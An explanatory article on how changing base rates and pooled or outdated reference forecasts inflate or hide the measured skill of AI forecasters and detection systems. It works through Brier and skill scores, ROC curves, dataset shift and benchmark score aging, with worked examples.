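# How Drifting Base Rates Distort the Evaluation of AI Forecasters and Monitors

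## Base rates, scores and reference forecasts

An AI forecaster is a program, now usually a large language model, that estimates the probability of a future event, such as a cut in interest rates next month. An AI monitor watches a stream of cases and raises an alarm when one looks like something it should catch, such as pneumonia on a chest X-ray. Evaluators grade both by comparing their output with what happened, and the grade depends on how common the event was as well as how good the system is. For example, a forecaster that answers 20% to every question without reading it has an average error, on the usual measure where 0 is perfect, of 0.34 when half of the events happen, 0.16 when a fifth do, and 0.07 when only one in twenty does. This forecaster seems to improve if events become rarer from one year to the next, and to get worse if they become more common, even though its answers stay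 the same.

### The Brier score

That example uses the Brier score, which Brier (1950) proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.64 (0.8 squared) when the event happens and 0.04 when it does not, so the average for such forecasts rises with the share of events that happen.

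That share is the base rate: the proportion of cases, in a stated population and period, in which the event happens. Suppose a forecaster knows the base rate *b* and nothing else, and so gives *b* as the answer every time. With probability *b* the event happens and the forecast costs (1−*b*)²; with probability 1−*b* it does not happen and the forecast costs *b*². The expected score is

*b*(1−*b*)² + (1−*b*)*b*² = *b*(1−*b*).

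A forecaster who always forecasts the base rate *b* has an expected score of *b*(1−*b*), which is 0.25 at a base rate of 50% and 0.0475 at 5%. A forecaster who always forecasts some other number *f* has an expected score of *b*(1−*b*) + (*f*−*b*)², where the second term is the penalty for having the base rate wrong. The 0.07 above is the sum of 0.0475, the expected score for forecasting the 5% base rate, and 0.0225, the penalty for forecasting 20% instead.

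Brier had already worked through a similar case, in which it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would score 0.42, while one who always said 20%, based on past records, would score worse, at 0.44. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are double those on today's scale.) He concluded that a forecaster deserves credit for recognising that a period will depart from normal, even if they cannot distinguish between the days within it. That is reasonable, but the size of the credit depends entirely on which records are used to define normal.

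*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) shows that average Brier scores can rank a forecaster who predicts rare events perfectly below one who knows nothing about them. In a set of 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%, a forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly and gives the base rate on the other questions averages about 0.125. Another forecaster gives the base rate on the 5% questions but reduces the error on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15. That forecaster averages about 0.10, which is lower and therefore better. Perfect prediction of the rare events improves the average so little because giving the base rate on those questions already scores about 0.05.

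### Reference forecasts and skill

Always forecasting the base rate earns a Brier score of 0.16 when the base rate is 20%, but the same score would be respectable at a base rate of 50%. To tell these cases apart, evaluators compare the system with a reference forecast, a simple forecast that it ought to beat. Meteorologists mostly use persistence, which assumes that the latest conditions will continue, or climatology, the long-run frequency or average for the place and season. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, whose members maintain a public guide to grading forecasts, recommends such comparisons because forecasts may be more accurate merely when the weather is easier to forecast.

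The skill score turns the comparison into a single number:

skill = 1 − BS / BS_ref,

where BS is the system's Brier score and BS_ref is the score of the reference forecast on the same cases. It is the share of the reference forecast's error that the system removes. A perfect forecaster gets 1, one no better than the reference gets 0, and one that does worse gets a negative number.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six language models on 3,000 settled yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no search and no context beyond the question. This was a backtest, a test in which a system forecasts past events as if their outcomes were still unknown. Backtests make most sense on events after the model's training cutoff, the date after which it should have seen no training data. On about 1,500 questions that settled on or after 30 June 2025, Claude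 Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025, scored 0.183, while forecasting the base rate every time scored 0.216. The model's skill is therefore 1 − 0.183/0.216, or about 0.15, which means its error was about 15% lower than that of the base-rate forecast.

The choice of reference can determine whether a model shows any skill at all. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on another forecasting system, mentions 0.25 as a baseline, as does much of the field. This is the score for answering 50% to every question. Opus 4.1's skill is 15% against the base rate and 27% against 0.25. Qwen2.5 7B, the smallest model in the test by Li and colleagues, scored 0.234, which is 8% worse than the base rate but 6% better than a flat 50%.

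An evaluator who uses a base rate as the reference must also choose the reference period, the span of past data used to calculate the rate. Li and colleagues took the rate from the same questions they were scoring. This reference is demanding because nobody could have known that rate beforehand, and Brier noted that a working forecaster would have to estimate it from past records. The choice matters little when the rate barely changes. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), 27.0% of the training questions resolved Yes, against 28.5% of the test questions. On the test set, the training rate gives a reference score of 0.2040 and the test rate gives 0.2038. The base model scored 0.1861, a skill of roughly 9% against either reference. Against a constant forecast of 50%, its skill would have been 26%.

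Raw scores can also improve while skill does not. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts:

BS = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability here is the gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate cases with different event rates. Uncertainty is *b*(1−*b*), which the forecaster cannot influence. Li and colleagues report this split for Claude Opus on questions that settled by the end of 2024 and on those from mid-2025 onwards. Its Brier score fell from 0.207 to 0.193, but the uncertainty term fell further, from 0.233 to 0.215. Measured against each period's base rate, skill fell from about 11% to about 10%. The Brier score improved because the later questions were a little easier for anyone who knew how often the answer was Yes, not because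 the model had become better at forecasting.

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, points out that a skill score of 1 requires foreseeing every outcome with certainty, which no forecaster can do when the available information leaves the outcome open. A skill of 15% might therefore be poor or close to the best anyone could manage from the question alone, and the score doesn't show which. Skill scores are also biased in small samples. Wheatcroft compares two systems that are equally good by construction, so the skill of one relative to the other should average zero. For the squared error of simple point forecasts, it instead averages −2/(N−2) with N forecasts, which is −0.25 for ten forecasts and about −0.02 for a hundred. Wheatcroft prefers the plain difference between two scores, which doesn't have this bias. But plain differences are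 hard to compare when base rates move, because a gain of 0.03 is most of the available error at a base rate of 5% and a small part of it at 50%. It is easy to report both the skill score and the plain difference.

### Measures for alarms

A monitor often gives a yes or a no instead of a probability, and evaluators then count four kinds of case. The Joint Working Group use an invented year of rain forecasts:

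| | Rain fell | No rain fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain forecast | 82 (hits) | 38 (false alarms) | 120 |
| No rain forecast | 23 (misses) | 222 (correct negatives) | 245 |
| Total | 105 | 260 | 365 |

The base rate is 105/365, or 29%. The hit rate, the share of real events that the system caught, is 82/105, or 78%. The false alarm rate, the share of non-events that set off an alarm, is 38/260, or 15%. Precision, the share of alarms that were true, is 82/120, or 68%. Meteorologists also use a "false alarm *ratio*", which is one minus precision, or 32% here. Readers easily confuse it with the false alarm rate because both have the 38 false alarms as their numerator, but the ratio divides them by the 120 alarms and the rate by the 260 non-events.

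Plain accuracy, the share of all forecasts that were correct, is 83%, but never forecasting rain would have been correct on 71% of the days.

The hit rate and the false alarm rate each use only one column of the table, so adding another hundred dry days of the same sort does not change the expected value of either. Precision uses both columns, so it changes with the base rate even when the detector stays the same.

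Many monitors produce a score, and an operator chooses the threshold above which it triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more events but causes more false alarms. Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well the scores separate events from non-events. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen event scores higher than a randomly chosen non-event, counting ties as half, so it is 0.5 for pure guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The rain table gives only one point on the curve, but joining that point to the two corners with straight lines gives an area of (1 + 0.78 − 0.15)/2, or about 0.82.

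Our forecaster that always answers 20% has an AUC of 0.5 at any base rate, as it should, since it gives every case the same score. However, the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a system halved all its probabilities, its AUC would stay the same, but anyone who took those probabilities at face value would be badly misled.

### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the process that produces the cases or their outcomes. Machine-learning researchers classify it by what stays the same.

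In label shift, the base rate changes, but events and non-events each look as they did before. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. An outbreak would explain the increase. More people would have pneumonia, but an infected lung would look the same on an X-ray as it did in August. Lipton and colleagues add that the real rate may well be above 5%, because a detector trained on so few pneumonia cases should tend to classify unclear cases as healthy.

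The inputs can also change while the probability of the event given any particular input stays the same, which is called covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The definition of a pedestrian stays the same, but the brightness and contrast are unlike anything in the training set, so the model may well do worse.

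Concept shift is a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives the example of changing the threshold above which a measurement counts as positive. If doctors lower the blood-pressure reading at which they diagnose hypertension, the share of patients with the diagnosis jumps even though no one's blood pressure has changed. Scores from before and after the change then measure performance on different tasks.

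All three kinds of shift can move the base rate, so you can't tell from a changed base rate alone which one occurred. A clinic that starts taking older patients will see more pneumonia even if the risk at each age stays the same, which is covariate shift. Examining the inputs doesn't always help either. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes an extreme case where the pictures stay the same but every cat is relabeled a dog. Nobody could detect that change from the pictures without new outcomes or an assumption about what has stayed fixed.

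### A changed world or a changed sample

The measured base rate can also change when no kind of event has become more or less likely. Suppose a question set is 80% long shots, which come true 10% of the time, and 20% toss-ups, which come true half the time. The overall base rate is 18%. If the organisers switch to equal numbers of each, it rises to 30%. It would also rise to 30% if they kept the original mix but long shots started coming true 25% of the time. In the first case, the evaluator needs a separate reference forecast for each kind of question and can base each one on the old rates. In the second, the old rate for long shots is out of date.

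Real question pools seldom allow such a clean separation. Dubrawski, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Anthony Aguirre of the forecasting platform Metaculus during the pandemic. By Aguirre's rough count, 54% of the platform's yes-or-no questions had resolved Yes since 1 March, compared with a historical average of about 30%. The expected Brier score of a forecaster that always predicted 30% would have worsened from 0.21 to 0.31. Aguirre took the change to mean that "things are happening". That may be right, but the percentages would also fit if people had asked more about developments already under way, as they may do in a crisis.

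The way researchers collect questions can also skew the base rate. Paleka and colleagues warn about questions written later from news reports, because the news mostly covers things that happened. In their example, a company shuts down early in 2025. A forecaster in 2024 could sensibly have been asked about its revenue for the third quarter of 2025, and the correct answer would have been zero. But few journalists write about a company that has closed, so a question set based on later news will probably leave that question out.

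News-based questions need not lean towards Yes, however. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* also uses questions about news events, but each was written only from information available before the outcome, and 28.5% resolved Yes. A base rate depends partly on the rule for writing questions, so it can differ between two test sets that use different rules.

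## How mixing periods with different base rates creates false skill

When evaluators combine groups of cases and compare a forecaster with a single overall base rate, the forecaster can appear skilful just by giving higher probabilities in groups where the event is more common. This is true even if it cannot tell apart the cases within any group. Meteorologists worked this out for places with different climates, and the same arithmetic applies to periods of time.

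### Two islands with unpredictable weather

In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) tried to explain why a ROC curve Hamill had published earlier, for wind speed forecasts five days ahead, showed much more skill than experience would suggest. They imagined an ocean planet with two small islands where nobody can forecast the weather. Daily maximum temperatures on both islands follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, but the mean is +α on the warm island and −α on the cool one. The best anyone can do is to forecast each island's long-run distribution every day.

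For each value of α, they simulated 40,000 days. They drew each day's temperature at random, then independently drew 100 forecast temperatures from the same island's distribution. The forecast probability of a temperature above zero was the share of these 100 that were above zero. Such forecasts contain no information about any particular day, so their skill should be zero. But as the islands' climates grew more different, the pooled Brier skill score and the area under the ROC curve both rose.

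The false skill comes from the reference forecast, which usually uses one base rate calculated from the whole sample. Here that rate is 50% for any value of α. If α is 1, the temperature is above zero on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cool one. A forecaster who gives each island's own rate every day gets a pooled Brier skill of 0.47. If α is 2, the same method gets 0.91.

Hamill and Juras point out that the climate difference would also inflate the scores of forecasts with real skill. When the islands' climates differ greatly, nearly every forecast scores close to perfect, so it is hard to tell a good model from a mediocre one.

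Their other experiment shows that pooling also gives some places more weight than others. It uses the equitable threat score (ETS), a common measure for yes-or-no rain forecasts:

ETS = (hits − chance hits) / (hits + false alarms + misses − chance hits).

"Chance hits" are the hits expected if the same number of alarms were issued at random. In the table of 365 rain forecasts above, there are 105 × 120/365, or 34.5, chance hits, so the ETS is (82 − 34.5)/(143 − 34.5), or 0.44. A perfect forecast scores 1, and random forecasts should score 0.

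The event is now a temperature above 2. Forecasts are again random on one island, and on the other they have a correlation of 0.9 with outcomes. At first, both islands have the same day-to-day spread of temperatures, so the event happens on about 2% of days on each. The random forecasts have an ETS of about 0, the good ones have 0.42, and the pooled table gives 0.19, close to the midpoint. Hamill and Juras then triple the spread on the island with good forecasts, which raises the event's frequency there to 26% of days and the ETS to 0.53. The average of the two islands' scores is now about 0.27, but the pooled ETS is 0.50 because more than 98% of all hits come from the island with good forecasts. If the good forecasts were on the island where the event is rare, pooling would understate the skill.

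The effect can be large in real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored one- to two-day forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in 24 hours across the contiguous United States, for every January and February from 1979 to 2003. They had produced all the forecasts with the same model and method. The equitable threat score (ETS) was about 0.415 when they pooled all places in a single table. It was about 0.28 when they sorted the places into six groups by how often it rained that much and averaged the groups' scores, weighted by group size. The forecasts did best in the south-east and on the west coast, where heavy rain was common, and those places dominated the pooled table.

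### From places to periods

Suppose that a forecaster knows the base rate *p*ₖ in each period *k* and nothing about individual cases. If a share *w*ₖ of the cases falls in period *k*, the expected Brier score over all periods is

Σ *w*ₖ*p*ₖ(1−*p*ₖ) = *p̄* − Σ *w*ₖ*p*ₖ² = *p̄*(1−*p̄*) − Var(*p*ₖ),

where *p̄* is the overall base rate and Var(*p*ₖ) is the variance of the rates between periods. The reference score is *p̄*(1−*p̄*), so the forecaster's pooled skill is

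skill = Var(*p*ₖ) / [*p̄*(1−*p̄*)].

If two periods have the same number of cases and base rates of 10% and 50%, the overall base rate is 30%, and always forecasting 30% gives a reference Brier score of 0.21. A forecaster that gives every case its period's base rate improves on that score by 0.04, the variance of the two base rates, so its skill is 0.04/0.21, or about 0.19. That is higher than the 0.15 that the best language model achieved on recent prediction-market questions, even though this forecaster has no skill within either period.

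The AUC is misleading too. Five in six events come from the 50% period, and nine in fourteen non-events come from the 10% period. A randomly chosen event therefore has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event 54% of the time, and the two tie 40% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.74, although the AUC within each period is 0.5.

Small changes in the base rate do much less harm, because false Brier skill grows with the square of the gap between the periods' rates. Two equal periods with base rates of 25% and 35% produce a false skill of only 0.012.

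Weather forecasters face the same problem when the climate warms during a test. *Influence of trends on subseasonal temperature prediction skill* (2022) shows with artificial forecasts that measured skill rises with the share of the variation that comes from the trend, even if the forecasts get the trend partly wrong. The effect also appears in extended-range forecasts from ECMWF, the European weather centre, and is currently strongest in the tropics.

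A medical AI study shows the same effect with hospitals instead of periods. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A model trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH.

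The model could have used the hospital as a clue to whether a patient had pneumonia, since a similar network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two hospitals. Zech and colleagues tested this by choosing training samples that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. A tenfold difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals improved results on new images from the same two hospitals, but not on images from Indiana. A monitor could learn to use time in the same way if its inputs reveal the date, for example through a new scanner or a change in file format.

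### False skill in the Murphy decomposition

Murphy's split of the Brier score shows where the false skill ends up. To calculate it, evaluators group the cases by the probability that the forecaster gave. If the forecaster gave probability *f*ⱼ in *n*ⱼ of the *N* cases, and the event happened in a share *o*ⱼ of those, then

reliability = Σ (*n*ⱼ/*N*)(*f*ⱼ − *o*ⱼ)²,

resolution = Σ (*n*ⱼ/*N*)(*o*ⱼ − *p̄*)²,

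uncertainty = *p̄*(1−*p̄*).

In the example with rates of 10% and 50%, the forecasts match the observed frequencies exactly, so the reliability term is 0. Uncertainty is 0.21. Resolution is the average of (0.1 − 0.3)² and (0.5 − 0.3)², which is 0.04. The Brier score is therefore 0 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.17, and all of the false skill is in the resolution term. The forecaster only distinguished one period from the other, so an evaluator who reads resolution as the ability to tell cases apart will be misled.

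Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the three terms are average scores or differences between them. Uncertainty is the score of the reference forecast. Recalibrating the forecasts means replacing each *f*ⱼ with the observed frequency *o*ⱼ. Resolution is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the reference, and reliability is how much worse the original forecasts score than the recalibrated ones. Evaluators can therefore replace the overall base rate with a better reference. Using each period's own rate as the reference lowers uncertainty in the example to 0.17 and resolution to 0.

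Siegert tried this on forecasts of average European summer temperature for 1983 to 2009, a period with a clear warming trend, using a relative of the Brier score for quantities, measured in degrees. When the baseline changed from the long-run distribution of temperatures to a simple forecast based on the previous summer, uncertainty fell from 0.215 to 0.179 and resolution fell from 0.079 to 0.043. The forecasts' skill fell from about 36% to 23%, while the reliability term stayed the same.

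### Mixed base rates in tests of language models

Li and colleagues avoided mixing periods in their prediction-market study by using separate base rates for the earlier and later halves of their sample. They drew their questions from more than 600,000 that Polymarket had settled between 2021 and 2026, in nine categories including sports, politics and weather. The published uncertainty terms imply base rates of about 37% and 31%, assuming that fewer than half of the questions in each period resolved Yes. The precaution made little difference in this case, because pooling the two halves would have created a false skill of only about 0.004.

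In the later period, all four Claude models beat the base rate, by 0.024 to 0.033 in Brier score. Qwen2.5 32B beat it by 0.006, which could be chance. In the earlier period, always forecasting the base rate scored about 0.233, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.196 and both Opus models scored 0.211. Sonnet 4.6, at 0.220, and Qwen2.5 32B, at 0.231, were not clearly better than the base rate.

Skill showed no consistent trend between the two periods, falling from about 16% to 14% for Sonnet 4.5 and rising from about 9% to 15% for Opus 4.1. The Murphy split for "Opus", given without a version number, shows a small fall instead. Resolution fell from 0.048 to 0.034, so the model was worse at separating likely from unlikely events, but an improvement in the reliability term from 0.023 to 0.012 partly offset this. The drop in resolution makes sense if the model remembered some of the earlier outcomes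 from its training data.

Other comparisons in the study are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues give no base rates for the categories. They conclude that a question's category affects the Brier score much more than the choice of Claude model does. Opus 4.1, for instance, scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports. But if about 12% of the questions in a category resolved Yes, a forecaster could score 0.102 by giving that base rate as the forecast for every question. Base rates can't explain everything, since Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 on the same 34 geopolitics questions.

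A changing base rate could also explain a pattern that Li and colleagues attribute to memory. For the Claude models, heavily traded questions were no harder than lightly traded ones in the earlier period but were harder in the later one. This would happen if the models remembered the outcomes of prominent events. It could also happen if the share of heavily traded questions that resolved Yes moved closer to half.

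The missing rates also matter for the main result, because a model might beat the overall base rate just by knowing which categories rarely resolve Yes. If the categories' base rates had a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points, knowing them would be enough to match Opus 4.1's lead of 0.033. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which tests models on questions from the prediction market Kalshi, also uses one overall base rate as its reference, and Li and colleagues report that most models did worse than it. Negative results like this would still hold if each group's own rate were the reference, because that could only make the reference harder to beat.

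### Scoring within groups

Hamill and Juras recommend grouping forecasts with similar base rates and scoring each group separately. If evaluators need a single number, they can pool the forecasts but use each group's own base rate as its reference. Or they can calculate a skill score for each group and average the scores, weighting each by the group's number of cases.

Both methods give the island forecasters zero skill, but only averaging fixes the unequal weights. *Exploring ensemble forecast calibration issues using reforecast data sets*, a set of slides, gives an example in which a forecaster predicts a 5% chance of heavy rain at two places and both stay dry. The normal rate is 5% at one place and 25% at the other, so the skill is 0 at the first and 0.96 at the second. The average skill is 0.48, but pooling the errors gives 0.92, because pooling weights each place by the reference forecast's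 error, which is 25 times larger at the second place.

The choice can reverse a ranking. These are the skill scores for the two forecasters in the example by Paleka and colleagues, with its 50 toss-ups and 50 rare events, and for a third who only knows the two base rates:

| Forecaster | One overall base rate as reference | Each group's own base rate as reference | Average of the two groups' skills |
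|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the two base rates | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect on rare events, base rate on toss-ups | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Better on toss-ups, base rate on rare events | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

Using each group's own base rate removes the false skill in the top row, but still favours the forecaster who is better on toss-ups. Averaging the groups' skill scores ranks the forecaster who is better on rare events first. Which ranking is more appropriate depends on how much the rare events matter to whoever uses the forecasts.

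Scoring in groups works badly when the groups are small. If 50 questions each have a 5% chance of resolving Yes, there is an 8% chance that none of them will. The observed base rate is then zero, so the reference forecast is perfect and the skill score is undefined. Hamill and Juras warn that even in less extreme cases, one unusual group can distort an average of skill scores.

They also warn that taking a group's base rate from the same cases that are being scored makes the reference forecast look too good. In groups of ten, the reference's error is on average 10% too low, so a forecaster who gave the exact true probabilities would get a skill of about −0.11. They prefer to take the rate from a long, independent record. If there isn't one, evaluators can calculate the rate for each case from the other cases.

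Hamill and Juras also suggest changing the event so that its base rate is the same everywhere. For the islands, the question would be whether the temperature will exceed that island's own median instead of zero. AI evaluators could do this with questions about quantities, such as prices or case counts, but not with questions about who wins an election or how a court rules, because those outcomes have no median. Hamill and Juras concede that the new event may not be the one the researcher wanted to know about. If the climate is changing, a median from old data will also no longer split the outcomes evenly.

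Their easiest suggestion is to run a forecast with no skill through the whole scoring procedure and check that it scores zero. For AI forecasters, this could be a program that gives each period's or category's base rate and ignores the question. In the example with rates of 10% and 50%, it would get a skill of 0.19 instead of zero, which would reveal the problem. Even if a procedure passes this check, other uninformed forecasts may not score zero. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that, for a wide class of measures, no score can both reward honest probabilities and treat all unskilled forecasts equally. For example, a constant forecast of 20% gets a negative Brier skill when the base rate is 5%.

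### Is anticipating a new base rate a skill?

One could object that all of this skill is real, since a forecaster who foresaw an event going from 10% to 50% of cases knew something useful. Livezey, Vinnikov and colleagues (2007), in *Estimation and Extrapolation of Climate Normals and Climatic Trends*, make this argument about seasonal climate forecasts, which forecasters have to express as departures from an official normal based on past decades. When the climate is changing, predicting the new normal becomes a key part of the forecast and the source of much of its skill.

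*The First Decade of Long-Lead U.S. Seasonal Forecasts* (Livezey and Timofeyeva, 2008) found evidence for this in the official US record. Apart from cold-season forecasts during a strong El Niño or La Niña, forecasts made a year ahead had almost the same skill as those made shortly before the season. Livezey and Timofeyeva concluded that this skill came from long-term trends, almost entirely due to climate change. They also argued that the forecasts could be valuable to many users, whatever the source of the skill.

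The objection is right that knowing each period's base rate is useful, but this is different from knowing which cases will turn out to be events. Skill measured against one overall rate reflects both kinds of knowledge, while skill measured against each period's own rate reflects only what the forecaster knew about individual cases. A hospital planning how many beds it needs next winter has to predict the total number of patients, while a doctor deciding whom to treat has to tell patients apart.

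The two scores can have opposite signs. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% in the first period and 30% in the second, when the true rates are 10% and 50%. Its expected Brier score is 0.19. Its skill is +0.10 against the overall rate of 30%, because it anticipated half of the increase. Its skill against each period's own rate is −0.12, because its forecast for the second period was 20 percentage points too low.

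A proper test of anticipation should use a reference based only on what people could have known at the time. The overall rate of 30% doesn't meet this requirement because it depends on outcomes from the second period. The next section covers references with the opposite problem, which rely on old data for too long.

A forecaster who correctly anticipates one jump in the base rate has been right once, even if the jump affects a thousand questions. Calculating the margin of error as if those questions were independent would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Paleka and colleagues raise a similar concern about questions whose answers all depend on one event, such as a presidential election. A lucky guess about that event can put an overconfident forecaster at the top of the ranking. They recommend testing forecasters on several periods, with a new forecast date for each.

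## Baselines and test results that have gone out of date

Suppose an evaluator calculates a base rate of 30% from past years and keeps it as the reference forecast after the true rate has fallen to 10%. A forecaster who knows the new rate, but nothing about individual cases, will seem skilful.

By the formula from the first section, an old reference *r* has an expected Brier score of *p*(1−*p*) + (*r*−*p*)² when the current base rate is *p*, while a forecaster who always answers *p* has *p*(1−*p*). The skill of that forecaster is therefore

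skill = (*r*−*p*)² / [*p*(1−*p*) + (*r*−*p*)²].

With *r* at 30% and *p* at 10%, this is 0.04/0.13, or about 0.31.

The direction of the change also matters. If the rate rises from 10% to 30% instead, the false skill is 0.04/0.25, or 0.16, because outcomes are harder to predict at a rate of 30% and the same penalty is therefore a smaller part of the total error. For the rise from about 30% to 54% that Aguirre counted at Metaculus, the false skill would be about 0.19.

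An old reference also inflates the scores of systems with real skill. If *F* is the false skill from the formula and *S* is a system's skill against the current base rate, then

measured skill = *F* + (1−*F*)*S*.

With *F* at 0.31, a system with a skill of 0.15 appears to have 0.41, and one with a skill of −0.11 appears to have 0.23. The ranking of the systems stays the same, but the gaps between them shrink by almost a third.

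Keeping an old reference *score* can cause the opposite error. When the base rate was 10%, always forecasting it gave a Brier score of 0.09. If the rate rises to 30% and evaluators still treat 0.09 as the score to beat, a system that scores 0.17 looks much worse than the baseline. But always forecasting the new rate would score 0.21, so the system's skill is about 0.19. The next section covers this problem in the human baseline collected in 2024 for the benchmark ForecastBench.

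### References with hindsight

An evaluator can avoid using an outdated base rate by calculating the rate from the test period, which Hamill and Juras note is common in meteorology. But this baseline uses outcomes that were not available when the forecasts were made, so comparing forecasts against it can hide real skill.

For example, suppose the rate has been 30% for years and then falls to 10% without warning. A forecaster gives a quarter of the cases a 60% chance and the rest 20%, for an average of 30%. The event happens in 40% of the cases in the high group and in none of the others. The forecaster separated the cases well but, like everyone else, expected too many events. Its Brier score is 0.10. Always forecasting 10% would have scored 0.09, so the forecaster's skill relative to that baseline is −0.11. Relative to always forecasting 30%, the rate people could have known, its skill is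 +0.23.

The reference may therefore use only what was known at the forecast date. An evaluator who grades forecasts from June should leave out any outcome that became known after June, even if the question opened in January. As outcomes at the new rate come in, the evaluator should include them rather than use 30% forever. A later section on moving normals discusses the harder question of how much weight to give them compared with older data.

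Hindsight may make little difference in practice. If Li and colleagues had used the rate of about 37% from the earlier half of their sample as the reference, Claude Opus 4.1's skill on recent questions would have been about 16% instead of 15%.

### How quickly test results age

Benchmark scores can go out of date just as base rates can. Someone who chooses a language model because it scored 80% on a test is implicitly forecasting that it will do about as well on next year's work. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) measures how accurate such forecasts are.

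They first checked whether the text that models learn from changes over time, using three large collections of web pages that start in 2013 and end between 2022 and 2025. Documents became longer and easier to compress, and the mix of topics and parts of speech moved steadily away from that of 2013. On one measure of meaning, the drift within a single collection was about as large as the gap between two of the collections in 2013, but only half as large as the gap between another pair.

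Some of this change comes from the sample rather than the world. The sharpest yearly shifts came in 2017, when Common Crawl, the web archive behind all three collections, widened its coverage and the number of websites in them doubled or tripled. AI-written text seems to have increased rapidly after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but the other trends had started years before.

To find out whether the drift affects performance, Thomas and colleagues trained a separate small language model on each year's text and tested it on every year. If L(*s*, *t*) is the prediction error of a model from year *s* on text from year *t*, the excess error is

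L(*s*, *t*) − L(*t*, *t*).

Subtracting L(*t*, *t*) adjusts for differences in how hard each year's text is to predict, much as using a current base rate does for the Brier score. The excess error grew smoothly with the gap between the years. It grew faster when models predicted later text than when they predicted earlier text, and models in use always face later text.

In their main experiment, Thomas and colleagues tested 19 open models on 12 datasets of dated examples from 1999 to 2025. Thirteen of the models came from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families, and the other six were versions of the six Qwen3 models with step-by-step reasoning turned on. The tasks included classifying patents, matching court rulings to the cases they cite and rating the severity of software flaws. For each model and dataset, they used the score from one period to predict the score in a later one.

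The prediction error rose steadily as the old score aged from one year to eight, and also from one month to 48, with large errors growing the most. But scores did not all drift the same way. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which Thomas and colleagues tested separately, did worse on newer examples when predicting scientific citations but better when answering questions about the news. An evaluator therefore can't correct an old score by subtracting a fixed amount for each year.

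Thomas and colleagues then compared the usual practice of averaging all past scores with persistence, which assumes that the next score will equal the latest. They also tried time-series methods, including Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting model. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Data | Average of all past scores | Latest score | Chronos-2 | Reduction from using the latest score |
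|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated datasets, yearly | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 35.1% |
| Dated datasets, monthly | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 19.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, monthly | 15.5 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 45.1% |

On the dated datasets, using the latest score gains only about one point for yearly data and less than half a point for monthly data. For monthly data, simple exponential smoothing, a weighted average that favours recent scores, did almost as well as Chronos-2. A single month's score is probably too noisy to rely on alone.

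The gain is much larger on LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems on which 28 models have public scores. This may be because models had seen the older problems in training, which would make their early scores too high. Thomas and colleagues checked this by using only problems from after each model's training cutoff. The latest score still had 39% lower error than the historical average, so memorised answers can't explain most of the gain. The sample has few target months and includes many closely related models, but leaving out any one month or model family made little difference.

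A changing base rate can't explain the whole pattern either. In a separate test, two Gemma 3 models judged whether Reddit posts with pictures were true or fake. The posts came from 2012 to 2019, before the models' training cutoff, and the balance of true and fake posts was the same every year. Older scores were still worse predictors than newer ones. So updating the base rate isn't enough to keep a test result current, because the cases can also change.

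These experiments measure accuracy on tasks with known answers, not the quality of probabilities for future events. Most of the examples are also older than the models, so the results are mainly evidence of how tasks change, and weaker evidence of how well a model handles events after its training.

### Choosing a model from old scores

Old scores matter most when they lead someone to choose the wrong model. On one dataset, where models classify scientific papers by subject from their titles, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest historical average in all 11 years tested, but Qwen3 32B with reasoning was the best model in ten of them. The average was dominated by years before Qwen overtook Llama. Thomas and colleagues call this the most severe failure they found. Across all the datasets, using the latest yearly score or a time-series forecast roughly halved the share of choices that lost more than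 two points of accuracy.

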